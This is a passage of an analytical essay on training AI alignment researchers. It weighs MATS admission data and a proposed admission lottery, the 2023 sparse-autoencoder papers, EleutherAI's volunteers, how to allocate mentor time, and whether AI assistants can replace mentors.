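| Cohort | How often an accepted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation between coding score and mentors' ratings |
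|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 |

MATS treats this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because mentors rated only people who had been admitted, and few of those can have been poor programmers. Coding skill could matter a great deal up to some level and very little beyond it, and the correlation among fellows would still be close to zero. This objection applies less to Yale EA, a student group whose fellowship had the same trouble with its application scores, because it rejected hardly anyone in some rounds, while MATS rejects most of its applicants.

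Selection can even turn a correlation negative. An applicant with a mediocre coding score who still gets into MATS probably has another strength, such as unusual knowledge of the field. In cohort 8.0, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission (a correlation of −0.33 for both). Because selection can produce this pattern, it doesn't show that learning to code makes people less committed.

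The ratings are also imprecise. MATS found that mentors' scores for different qualities mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, although completed applications rose from 878 for 7.0 to 1,296 for 9.0. The extra applicants may have been no better than the earlier ones, or mentors may judge fellows against one another, which would keep the average about the same however good the cohort was.

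### No comparison with rejected applicants

None of this shows what the fellows would have done without MATS. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for such evidence at 17 programmes, including MATS, Anthropic's fellows programme, and SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. None had published a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She found MATS one of the most transparent of the 17. Only AI Safety Camp, one of the least well funded, had commissioned an outside assessment, from Arb Research, and published it in full.

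According to Kidd, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never released the results. After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which runs short training courses, published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

Thomas-Walters suspects that the results MATS reports as the programme's effect may instead reflect its skill at choosing people. She points out that 30% of the alumni in the 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend, and argues that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment anyway. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because MATS also provides housing and food, and people who would give up three months' pay for a mentor may expect to gain a lot from one.

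She proposes to fix this by comparing applicants who scored just above the admission line with those just below it, as Jacob and Lefgren did for NIH fellowships. Application scores already exist, and anyone can check online who works in the field 18 months later. The design would be hard to use at MATS, though, because the final decision depends on mentors' rankings, not on a single score. A combined score helps decide which applicants reach the mentors. But in 2026 mentors ranked hardly any of the applicants who only just got that far, so those just above and just below that cutoff had almost the same chance of a place.

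The 63 people on the 2026 waiting list would be a better group to follow. At least one stream had ranked each of them, so they had passed every stage that the weakest successful applicants had. MATS could compare the two groups' later work at little cost and without changing how it admits anyone. Mentors still preferred the people they took, so some selection effect would remain.

### Admission by lot

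A lottery among borderline applicants would remove it. Each mentor would first choose the people they definitely wanted. For a remaining place, the mentor would name two acceptable candidates, and MATS would toss a coin to choose between them. No mentor would have to work with anyone they considered unsuitable. This resembles the CeMENT workshop's method of drawing lots within each research field.

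Suppose half of borderline applicants would publish within 18 months if MATS rejected them, and 70% if it admitted them. A trial would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so filling 30 places in each cohort by lottery would almost reach that number in a year. After 18 months of follow-up for the last cohort, the result would be available about two and a half years after the first draw.

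Kidd opposed random admission in the discussion that followed the audit. He expects very powerful AI within a few years and thinks admitting slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. These mentors are volunteers and insist on choosing whom they work with. He also said that many of the programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait.

The delay is a serious objection for anyone who shares his expectations. The worry about weaker fellows is less convincing, because MATS's own analysts concluded that fine-grained ranking among the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. Thomas-Walters also cites ratings that LawrenceC collected from a senior researcher, who reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers. The later ratings typically differed from the first by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two strongest performers was initially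 rated below average. If experienced judges are this uncertain, tossing a coin between two similar candidates would do very little to weaken the cohort.

Kidd also argued that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, and doesn't need to be the only reason they get there. A trial could also test whether it does speed them up, by measuring how long each group took to find a first job in AI safety.

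A participant in the discussion who had worked with ML4Good raised a different problem. He thought the top three people on a course often had more impact than the other 12 combined, and a lottery among borderline applicants would never include them. Thomas-Walters, answering another commenter who had asked about such exceptional people, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The lottery can't show who is right, but its results would still be the most relevant evidence for a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places, since those places would go to borderline applicants.

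People who lost the draw might still find a mentor. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. Rejected applicants can apply to those other fellowships too, and MATS encourages them to reapply. The trial would therefore measure what MATS adds over the next best option, which for some people is a similar fellowship.

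A funder could measure what a mentored place adds to a solo grant by offering everyone who lost the draw the same stipend and computing budget to work alone for the same 12 weeks. Any difference in results would then be the combined effect of the mentor, the research manager and the peers.

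## Alignment results from outside the laboratories: sparse autoencoders and EleutherAI

Supporters of independent research have no trial to cite, so they argue from examples. Two of the best known come from outside the large AI laboratories. In September 2023, a group of five published a way of using sparse autoencoders to split a language model's internal activity into understandable parts, a few weeks before the AI company Anthropic published similar work. In 2020, volunteers on the chat platform Discord founded EleutherAI, which went on to release large datasets and open language models. How useful these examples are as evidence about working without a mentor depends on who helped the two groups.

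### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it fire. One explanation for such neurons, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

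A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these combinations, which researchers call features. It takes the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers *x*, and approximates it as a sum of features *f* in different amounts *c*:

*x* ≈ *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + *c*₃*f*₃ + …

Training looks for the features and amounts that minimise

(squared error in reconstructing *x*) + α × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …)

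The amounts can't be negative, so the second term penalises every feature in use, and most amounts end up at zero. Raising α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Logan Riggs Smith, one of the group of five, gives an example in his post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. At the end of the text "Let u be f(8). Let w", his autoencoder represented the model's activity as about 4 times a feature for the letter w plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable.

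### The two papers

The small group's paper was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Anthropic's followed on 4 October.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Language model | Two public models with several layers | Anthropic's own one-layer model |
| Examples of *x* used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
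| Most features, relative to the length of *x* | 8 times | 256 times |
| Judge of whether features made sense | OpenAI's language models | One of the authors, and Anthropic's model Claude |

Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature after reading text that activated it. They scored the feature by how well GPT-3.5 could use that description to predict its activity on other text. Their features scored far higher than the alternatives in the model's early layers, but hardly better in the last. By editing the features, they could also change how a model completed sentences, such as one about who was given a snack, with fewer edits than a standard statistical method needed. But the features left out a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, from 25 to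 40.

Bricken and colleagues had more kinds of evidence. One of them scored 412 samples of activity without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even guess what they represented, and 12 for features. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The features preserved 79% of the neuron layer's contribution to the model's predictions. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model wrote text that fitted their interpretation of it. They also tried the method on a model with randomly shuffled weights, and could make little sense of the features, apart from those that responded to a single word or symbol.

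Anthropic's evidence was stronger but came from a simpler model. The smaller group had at least shown that the method gave promising results in models with several layers, like those people use.

### Who guided the small group, and who paid

Others had already identified the problem the newcomers worked on. In 2022 Anthropic researchers had suggested dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as a way to deal with superposition. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, the company that ran Refine, then showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. They wrote in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that they were sharing unfinished results so that others could build on them. Cunningham, Smith and Robert Huben replicated part of this work. Sharkey answered questions about it and later became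 the last author of their paper.

Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

The small group also got advice from other experienced people. Smith thanks the MATS mentor Neel Nanda for pushing him to be more exact and rigorous. Adam Jermyn, who scored the features for Anthropic's paper, had commented on a draft of the small group's paper. Trenton Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before becoming the first author of Anthropic's paper. The two groups ran their own experiments but were in contact with the same people throughout.

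Cunningham was also a MATS fellow during part of the project. Nobody has published how often Sharkey or anyone else reviewed the group's work, so it is hard to say how much supervision they had. But the project had a specialist as coauthor and a fellow from a mentored programme, which makes it a poor example of unsupervised research, though a much better one of newcomers doing important work outside a large laboratory.

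Several organisations supported the work. EleutherAI provided computing donated by CoreWeave, and OpenAI gave free use of its models. Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. LTFF lists two grants of $40,000 to Smith, one of them for an apparently different project on tools to help alignment researchers. It also lists $35,923 for Cunningham and $7,929 for Aidan Ewart. The grants to Cunningham and Ewart, and Smith's for sparse autoencoders, are dated October 2023, after the paper appeared. Cunningham's was partly for drafting a paper during MATS, so he probably applied earlier. Even so, much of LTFF's money went to people who had already shown they could do the work, as Sempere had recommended.

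As with AI Safety Camp, several organisations can count the same paper as a success. MATS lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, as the work of its fellow, EleutherAI lists it among its own publications, and LTFF claims some credit for it.

### What the work was worth

Linchuan Zhang, the main author of LTFF's report on these grants, considered the independent and Anthropic work on sparse autoencoders, taken together, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. Zhang also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers, but acknowledged not being an expert in the field.

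A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft disagreed strongly. According to Zhang and colleagues, this person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to justify building on the method. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

Later research gives the objection some support. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common quality scores were broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. So a good score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Cunningham and colleagues relied heavily on automated scores, whereas Bricken and colleagues had checked a shuffled model by eye. But the small group's editing experiment doesn't depend on those scores, and results from different models made both papers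 more believable.

The field would probably have adopted the method at about the same time without the small group, because Anthropic was already working on it and published within weeks. If so, the grants' most lasting benefit may have been the researchers they helped to train.

Researchers have also become less sure of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for them on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both teams had become less committed to the larger project that sparse autoencoders were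 meant to serve, though this does not imply that either considered the autoencoders useless.

Other researchers question whether the method was needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ordinary neurons describe its activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This is compatible with the 2023 observations, because a neuron can respond to unrelated texts on different occasions and still contribute one concept at a time. But it weakens the case for training a second network to separate the concepts that neurons represent.

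*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely, but its sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones needed more neurons for each word or part of a word. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

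The argument about neurons is unsettled, and sparse autoencoders are still among the standard tools. A funder reviewing these grants in early 2024 would probably have called them a great success but might be more hesitant now, even though the researchers' work in 2023 has not changed.

### EleutherAI's volunteers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to make a public version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept closed. In the retrospective *EleutherAI*, five members of the group (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) write that most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. By 2022 the group had released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and several language models. The largest had 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), more than any other public English-language model at the time.

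Anyone could join the Discord server and propose a project. One person would usually run the first experiments alone, then recruit volunteers and ask for a share of the group's computing power. Companies and individual donors paid for much of it. The group had no formal membership, and the retrospective mentions no system for assigning mentors. Instead, people worked in public channels where anyone, including academic researchers, could comment. Three of the retrospective's five authors also had university affiliations, so not everyone in the group was an amateur.

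Many volunteers were probably unsupervised in the strict sense, but they could ask for help with a broken experiment at any hour and might get an answer from someone on another continent. A newcomer on a solo grant may not have this kind of help.

Phang and colleagues say they saw people with little background in computer science and no research experience become core contributors, or even lead projects, within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal and don't say how many people there were. They also say that many members never joined a project, and that some volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it. Open-source software projects lose most of their newcomers too, but researchers can count how many leave those projects. Nobody has published the share of EleutherAI's members who contributed much.

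EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in 2023. Phang and colleagues had already warned that the group needed ways to keep and reward good contributors, and salaries are an obvious way to do both.

Much of the early work also suited volunteers better than alignment research usually does. OpenAI had already shown that a model like GPT-3 was possible, so volunteers didn't have to question whether the goal made sense. Engineers could contribute without knowing how to choose a research question, and they could measure whether a model was improving as they trained it. The group also hosted alignment discussions and a reading group for beginners, but its interpretability research was still unpublished when the retrospective appeared.

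EleutherAI's tools may have mattered more to alignment than its early research did. Cunningham and colleagues studied its Pythia models and trained their autoencoders on text from its Pile dataset. Anthropic also used the Pile for its one-layer model.

### Why newcomers could contribute

Public models and data made it easy to try things. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on a single graphics card, so a mistake might waste an afternoon instead of a month. Smith could post early results, invite strangers to join the project on Discord and get criticism long before journal reviews would have arrived.

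The subject was also new, so newcomers had little to catch up on. Researchers had applied related methods to language before, but Anthropic's work on superposition dated only from 2022, so a specialist in sparse autoencoders for language models had perhaps a year's head start. In an older field, a beginner might need several years to learn what others had already tried.

Finally, more experienced people at Anthropic and Conjecture had chosen a promising question and suggested how to answer it before Cunningham and his colleagues began. This case is less relevant to the independent researchers who Wentworth hopes will find new directions for the field, because they have to do that work themselves.

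Public models are still easy to get, but Zhang and colleagues wrote that LTFF would be stricter with interpretability grants because others were now funding and hiring in the area. A newcomer to a popular topic now has more people to ask for advice, but is also more likely to find that someone has already run the experiment.

### Successes without a count of attempts

A single success shows that success is possible, but a funder also needs to know how often attempts succeed. LTFF's list for May 2023 to March 2024 includes more than 20 grants whose descriptions mention interpretability, and many more people tried similar work in other years or without a grant. If sparse autoencoders were the one great success, the success rate would be 5% among 20 attempts but 0.2% among 500.

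Comparing famous examples from each group doesn't show which group succeeds more often. Suppose 400 people work alone and produce two breakthroughs, while 100 people work with mentors and produce one. The people working alone have twice as many breakthroughs but half the success rate, 0.5% against 1%. Even with a full count, someone would have to decide which group the sparse autoencoder paper belongs in, since Cunningham was a MATS fellow, Smith had individual grants and Sharkey worked at a research organisation.

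## Sharing out mentors' time in alignment training

An organisation that trains alignment researchers has a limited budget and limited mentor hours. It can give a few fellows a lot of guidance, give many fellows a little, or pay some people to work alone. The best choice depends on whether it runs out of money or mentor hours first.

### Mentors, places and money

Plenty of researchers volunteer to mentor in alignment, although people in the field often call mentors its bottleneck. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied to mentor in the winter 2024–25 MATS programme. Together they expected to take 223 fellows, while MATS had planned for about 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor.

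Twelve experienced people in the field rated the 87 people who applied to be mentors. MATS accepted 38, generally those who scored at least 7 out of 10, plus some who scored between 5 and 7 and made the research more varied. It chose the cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so some of those it turned away might have been good mentors. But several of the mentors it accepted took fewer fellows than it offered them, and the program ended up with 77 fellows. The mentors MATS most wanted were short of time, even though many others were willing to mentor.

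Mentors also can't easily cover for one another, because they work on different subjects. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants who worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems but only 7 of the 24 who worked on interpretability. In summer 2026, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 fellows who accepted a place joined their first-choice stream, and another 26 joined their second or third choice.

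In a later request for donations towards the 2026 programmes, Kidd called MATS well funded but sought more money for a third yearly cohort. He put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Money has therefore limited the number of places at MATS at least as clearly as a shortage of mentors has.

Employers describe a more serious shortage. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. He concluded that even organisations with money to hire couldn't absorb many juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few before quality falls. These organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. MATS could still have a surplus of volunteer mentors, because a fellow may take an hour of a mentor's week for three months, while an employee needs supervision for much longer. The mentor also gets some help with research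 and a close look at a possible recruit.

The limit can also be a shortage of applicants whom the selectors consider good enough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships this year, and reports that many fellowships still accept fewer people than they have room for. It also says that senior researchers are scarce, but it relies heavily on what MATS and Kidd have published, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

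### Six mentor hours

The choice depends on which resource is scarce, as an example with invented success rates shows. Suppose a fellow costs $27,000 for about three months, which was the stipend and computing budget at MATS in summer 2026. On average, a fellow working alone produces 0.2 useful projects, one with an hour of mentoring a week produces 0.4, and one with two hours a week produces 0.5. The organisation has six mentor hours a week.

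| Plan | Fellows | Total cost | Useful projects | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours each | 3 | $81,000 | 1.5 | $54,000 |
| One hour each | 6 | $162,000 | 2.4 | $67,500 |
| Two hours for three fellows, none for the other three | 6 | $162,000 | 2.1 | $77,000 |
| No mentoring | 6 | $162,000 | 1.2 | $135,000 |

If money is scarce, giving each fellow two hours of mentoring is best, because it produces the cheapest projects. If mentors' time is scarce, one hour each is better, because the same six hours produce 2.4 projects instead of 1.5. The extra 0.9 projects cost $81,000, or $90,000 per project. Once six fellows have an hour each, any further fellow has to work alone, at $135,000 per project. A funder who values a useful project at $100,000 should therefore pay for only six fellows, while one who values it at $200,000 should also pay for fellows to work alone.

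The $27,000 excludes housing, meals, travel and staff. Using Kidd's figure of $40,800, each successful project by a fellow with one mentor hour a week costs $102,000. Someone on a solo grant needs no research manager or shared office, so that grant might still cost $27,000. If it did, solo grants would produce successful projects more cheaply if people working alone succeeded 27% of the time instead of 20%.

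Fellows are also getting more expensive. For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical subjects. A fellow who used the full computing budget for three months would cost about $67,000 before housing. Higher costs per fellow strengthen the case for giving current fellows more of a mentor's time.

Spreading the hours thinly works in this example only because the first hour helps so much. If one hour a week raised the rate to just 0.3, six fellows with an hour each would produce 1.8 projects, while giving three of them two hours and the others none would produce 2.1. The two plans tie at a rate of 0.35. If a mentor needs half an hour to catch up on the week's work, the true rate could easily be above or below that.

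Nobody has measured these rates. A trial would need about 350 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 0.4 success rate from a 0.3 one. That is about two years of MATS cohorts at their current size.

### People with a record

Mentors usually pick the strongest applicants, who may need mentoring least. Suppose an experienced applicant would produce 0.45 projects alone and 0.5 with an hour of mentoring a week, while a newcomer would go from 0.2 to 0.4. A funder who supports both and has one mentor hour a week gets 0.85 projects in total by giving it to the newcomer and 0.7 by giving it to the experienced applicant. This is the best argument for solo grants to people who have already done good work, as Sempere suggested. It fails if strong people gain more from a mentor than weak ones do, for example because a good mentor can direct them to a harder and more important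 problem.

A grantee who works alone may also finish a good project and have nobody to vouch for them. Teichman found that employers most trust the judgment of someone who has worked directly with the applicant, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. A senior researcher could remedy this by reviewing the work at the start, middle and end of the grant, for two hours each time. That would take six hours, half as much as weekly one-hour meetings over 12 weeks.

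### Choosing the problem or carrying it out

At MATS, fellows usually settle the scope of a project with their mentor in the first few weeks and then check in regularly. Mentors could arguably spend even more of their time early, because a badly chosen question can waste the whole programme, while a mistake in the code may waste a few days. A mentor with twelve hours for a project could spend three hours a week on it for the first two weeks and 36 minutes a week after that.

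However, research questions change as results come in. Scores on research plans at MATS hardly predicted publication, so a good plan may matter less than responding well to results. A mentor who hands over a question also deprives the newcomer of practice in choosing one. Teichman describes the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance as perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to cultivate. A mentor could instead ask the newcomer for several proposals and criticise them, which takes longer than assigning a project but leaves the choice with the newcomer.

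### Research managers and peers

A research manager can take over part of a mentor's job. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, did a doctorate in AI and then decided against a research career. He reports that fellows say research management helps them get 18% more done on average. If each manager looks after about six fellows, the total gain is roughly the output of one more fellow. Filan thinks these figures are plausible but not obviously right.

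In the example, a manager who raised the output of six fellows, each with an hour of mentoring, by 18% would add 0.43 projects. Getting the same increase from extra people working alone would cost about $58,000, so a manager who costs less than that for three months is better value, if the fellows' estimate of 18% is accurate. But people are poor judges of what a programme did for them. One former fellow, commenting on Filan's account, put the gain from his own manager at more than 100%.

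Managers also come from a larger pool than mentors, because they need technical knowledge but don't have to be leading researchers. Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists managers among the hardest people to find.

Peers can help each other without taking up more of a mentor's time. The median fellow in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two others. If the mentor meets all three together, each also hears the advice given to the other two. Peers can also spot a bug, or talk someone out of giving up, when the mentor is busy. They are less likely to notice that a whole project is misconceived, especially if they have all read the same forums, as Shimi's recruits to Refine had.

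### Handing over

Many open-source newcomers stop contributing soon after their mentoring ends, so ending it abruptly may be a mistake. A mentor could instead reduce the meetings gradually, seeing a fellow for two hours a week in the first four weeks, one hour in the next four and half an hour in the last four. That takes 14 hours, two more than meeting for an hour every week.

Tapering would also show mentors how someone works with little help. Some employers told Teichman that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A mentor who gives a steady hour a week may never learn which kind of researcher they have. A longer programme also helps. MATS says fellows with its Anthropic mentors frequently get further funding and mentoring to finish their projects. No study has tested whether a gradual handover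 keeps more people in research than a sudden one.

### AI assistants in place of mentors

A newcomer can now ask an AI assistant about a failed experiment at any hour, so people working alone may succeed far more often than they did in 2018. Nobody seems to have compared newcomers who have an AI assistant with those who have a mentor.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), is the closest study of unsupervised beginners. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned each person to use either leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference well within chance. The AI group tended to get further before failing, though,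 and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

More than nine in ten participants failed with or without AI, which suggests they needed something that neither group had. The trial had no mentored group, though, so it can't show that a teacher would have supplied it. Manual skill also matters much more in laboratory work than in alignment research, which mostly happens on computers. The models in the trial are now about 18 months old.

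*METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an AI mentor designed to take undergraduates from an idea to a paper. It searches the literature, checks methods and remembers earlier conversations. Across 90 requests for help, AI judges preferred its answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 71% of the time and to GPT-5's 54% of the time. The evaluation used simulated students, so it doesn't show whether real students would do better research with the mentor.

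AI can do some of a beginner's work. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) examines whether a language model outperforms a first-year doctoral student on a problem in economic theory. Given an early paper on the problem, the model matched a later paper's upper bound in all three trials but made no progress on the lower bound. Newer models would probably do better. The harder question for training is what the student learns when the model does the work.

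Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. Their scores seemed to depend on how they used it. People who asked for explanations or worked to understand the generated code averaged 65% to 86%, depending on their approach, while those who left most of the thinking to the assistant averaged 24% to 39%. Participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the task lasted at most 35 minutes. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who had asked for help did worse once they no longer had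 it.

Doctoral students are also using AI for some of their writing. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) detected AI-generated text in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and in none from before 2023. Graduates whose dissertations contained such text were less likely than others in the same programme and year to enter academic research. AI use may not explain this difference, because students already heading for industry have less reason to work hard on a dissertation.

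### More work for mentors

AI can also use up mentors' time. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code and read the programme's private mailing list. AI helped mentors welcome newcomers and do a first check of their code. But a good proposal or a working fix no longer showed that the applicant understood it. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply.

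Mentors responded by holding live interviews and favouring people with months of visible contributions. One mentor estimated that code written with AI took 20% to 30% longer to review. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't keep up. These are the views of a few mentors, and the researchers interviewed no newcomers. If checking makes each fellow take 25% more of a mentor's time, a mentor who could supervise six fellows in six hours a week could supervise fewer than five.

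Some mentors found that asking newcomers to explain their code let them check the work and taught the newcomers something. Asking for explanations suits alignment training better than a ban on AI, which mentors in the study found almost impossible to enforce.

In the cost example, AI could make mentors either less or more valuable. If it raises the success rate of people working alone from 0.2 to 0.35 and does nothing for fellows with mentors, a solo project costs about $77,000 and the first hour of mentoring adds only 0.05 projects. If AI instead doubles every rate because everyone can run experiments faster, the first hour adds 0.4 projects, twice as much as without AI. The second possibility fits Teichman's interviews better, since employers said that senior engineers use AI tools much more effectively than juniors, who often accept poorly designed code.

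### Whether laboratories still need juniors

If AI agents can run experiments, a laboratory might choose to buy computing power instead of training a beginner. The evidence so far is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Junior scientists who used AI took an estimated 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for those who did not. But teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists and only 11% fewer established ones. Juniors may find fewer openings, but those who get one may be promoted faster.

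Most of the AI in those data is older machine learning for analysing results, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots as mentors. Juniors who used AI may also have belonged to richer laboratories. Someone who publishes many papers has more chances to use AI in at least one, which would make AI users look more successful even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues found that AI users still published more than scientists with similar early careers, which partly answers this objection. They also found that papers using AI covered a slightly narrower range of topics, a drawback for a field that hopes newcomers will find new directions.

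Economists who use AI don't seem to be dropping their assistants. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compares working papers by the same economist and finds that they credit 0.68 more research assistants when they disclose using AI for more than writing. This may be because economists use AI mainly on large projects, which need more people anyway. The paper also cites a finding by Jiang and Wang that AI has narrowed the productivity gap between economists with assistants and those without, so AI probably does replace some of assistants' work.

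*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 62 million workers in the wider economy, which found that firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors, mainly because they slowed junior hiring, but kept adding senior staff. The alignment organisations that Teichman interviewed similarly expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, and more people who can judge what is worth doing.

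*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) proposes that physics students spend less time writing code and more time learning to ask good questions and to judge whether a result is trustworthy. This would not necessarily save mentors time. In *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026), a mathematician who supervises undergraduates wants to avoid giving them easy problems, so that their projects still show what they can do. Finding suitable problems is hard work for the supervisor.

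*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that laboratories that stop taking juniors will eventually run out of experienced researchers. The cost example leaves this out because it counts projects but not future mentors. Suppose one fellow in ten goes on to mentor others for six hours a week. Training ten fellows for 12 weeks, at an hour a week each, takes 120 mentor hours, which the new mentor gives back in 20 weeks. Mentoring could then be worthwhile even if AI could do all the fellows' projects. But a fellow may need years to become a good mentor, so this benefit matters less to people who, like Kidd, expect very powerful AI soon.
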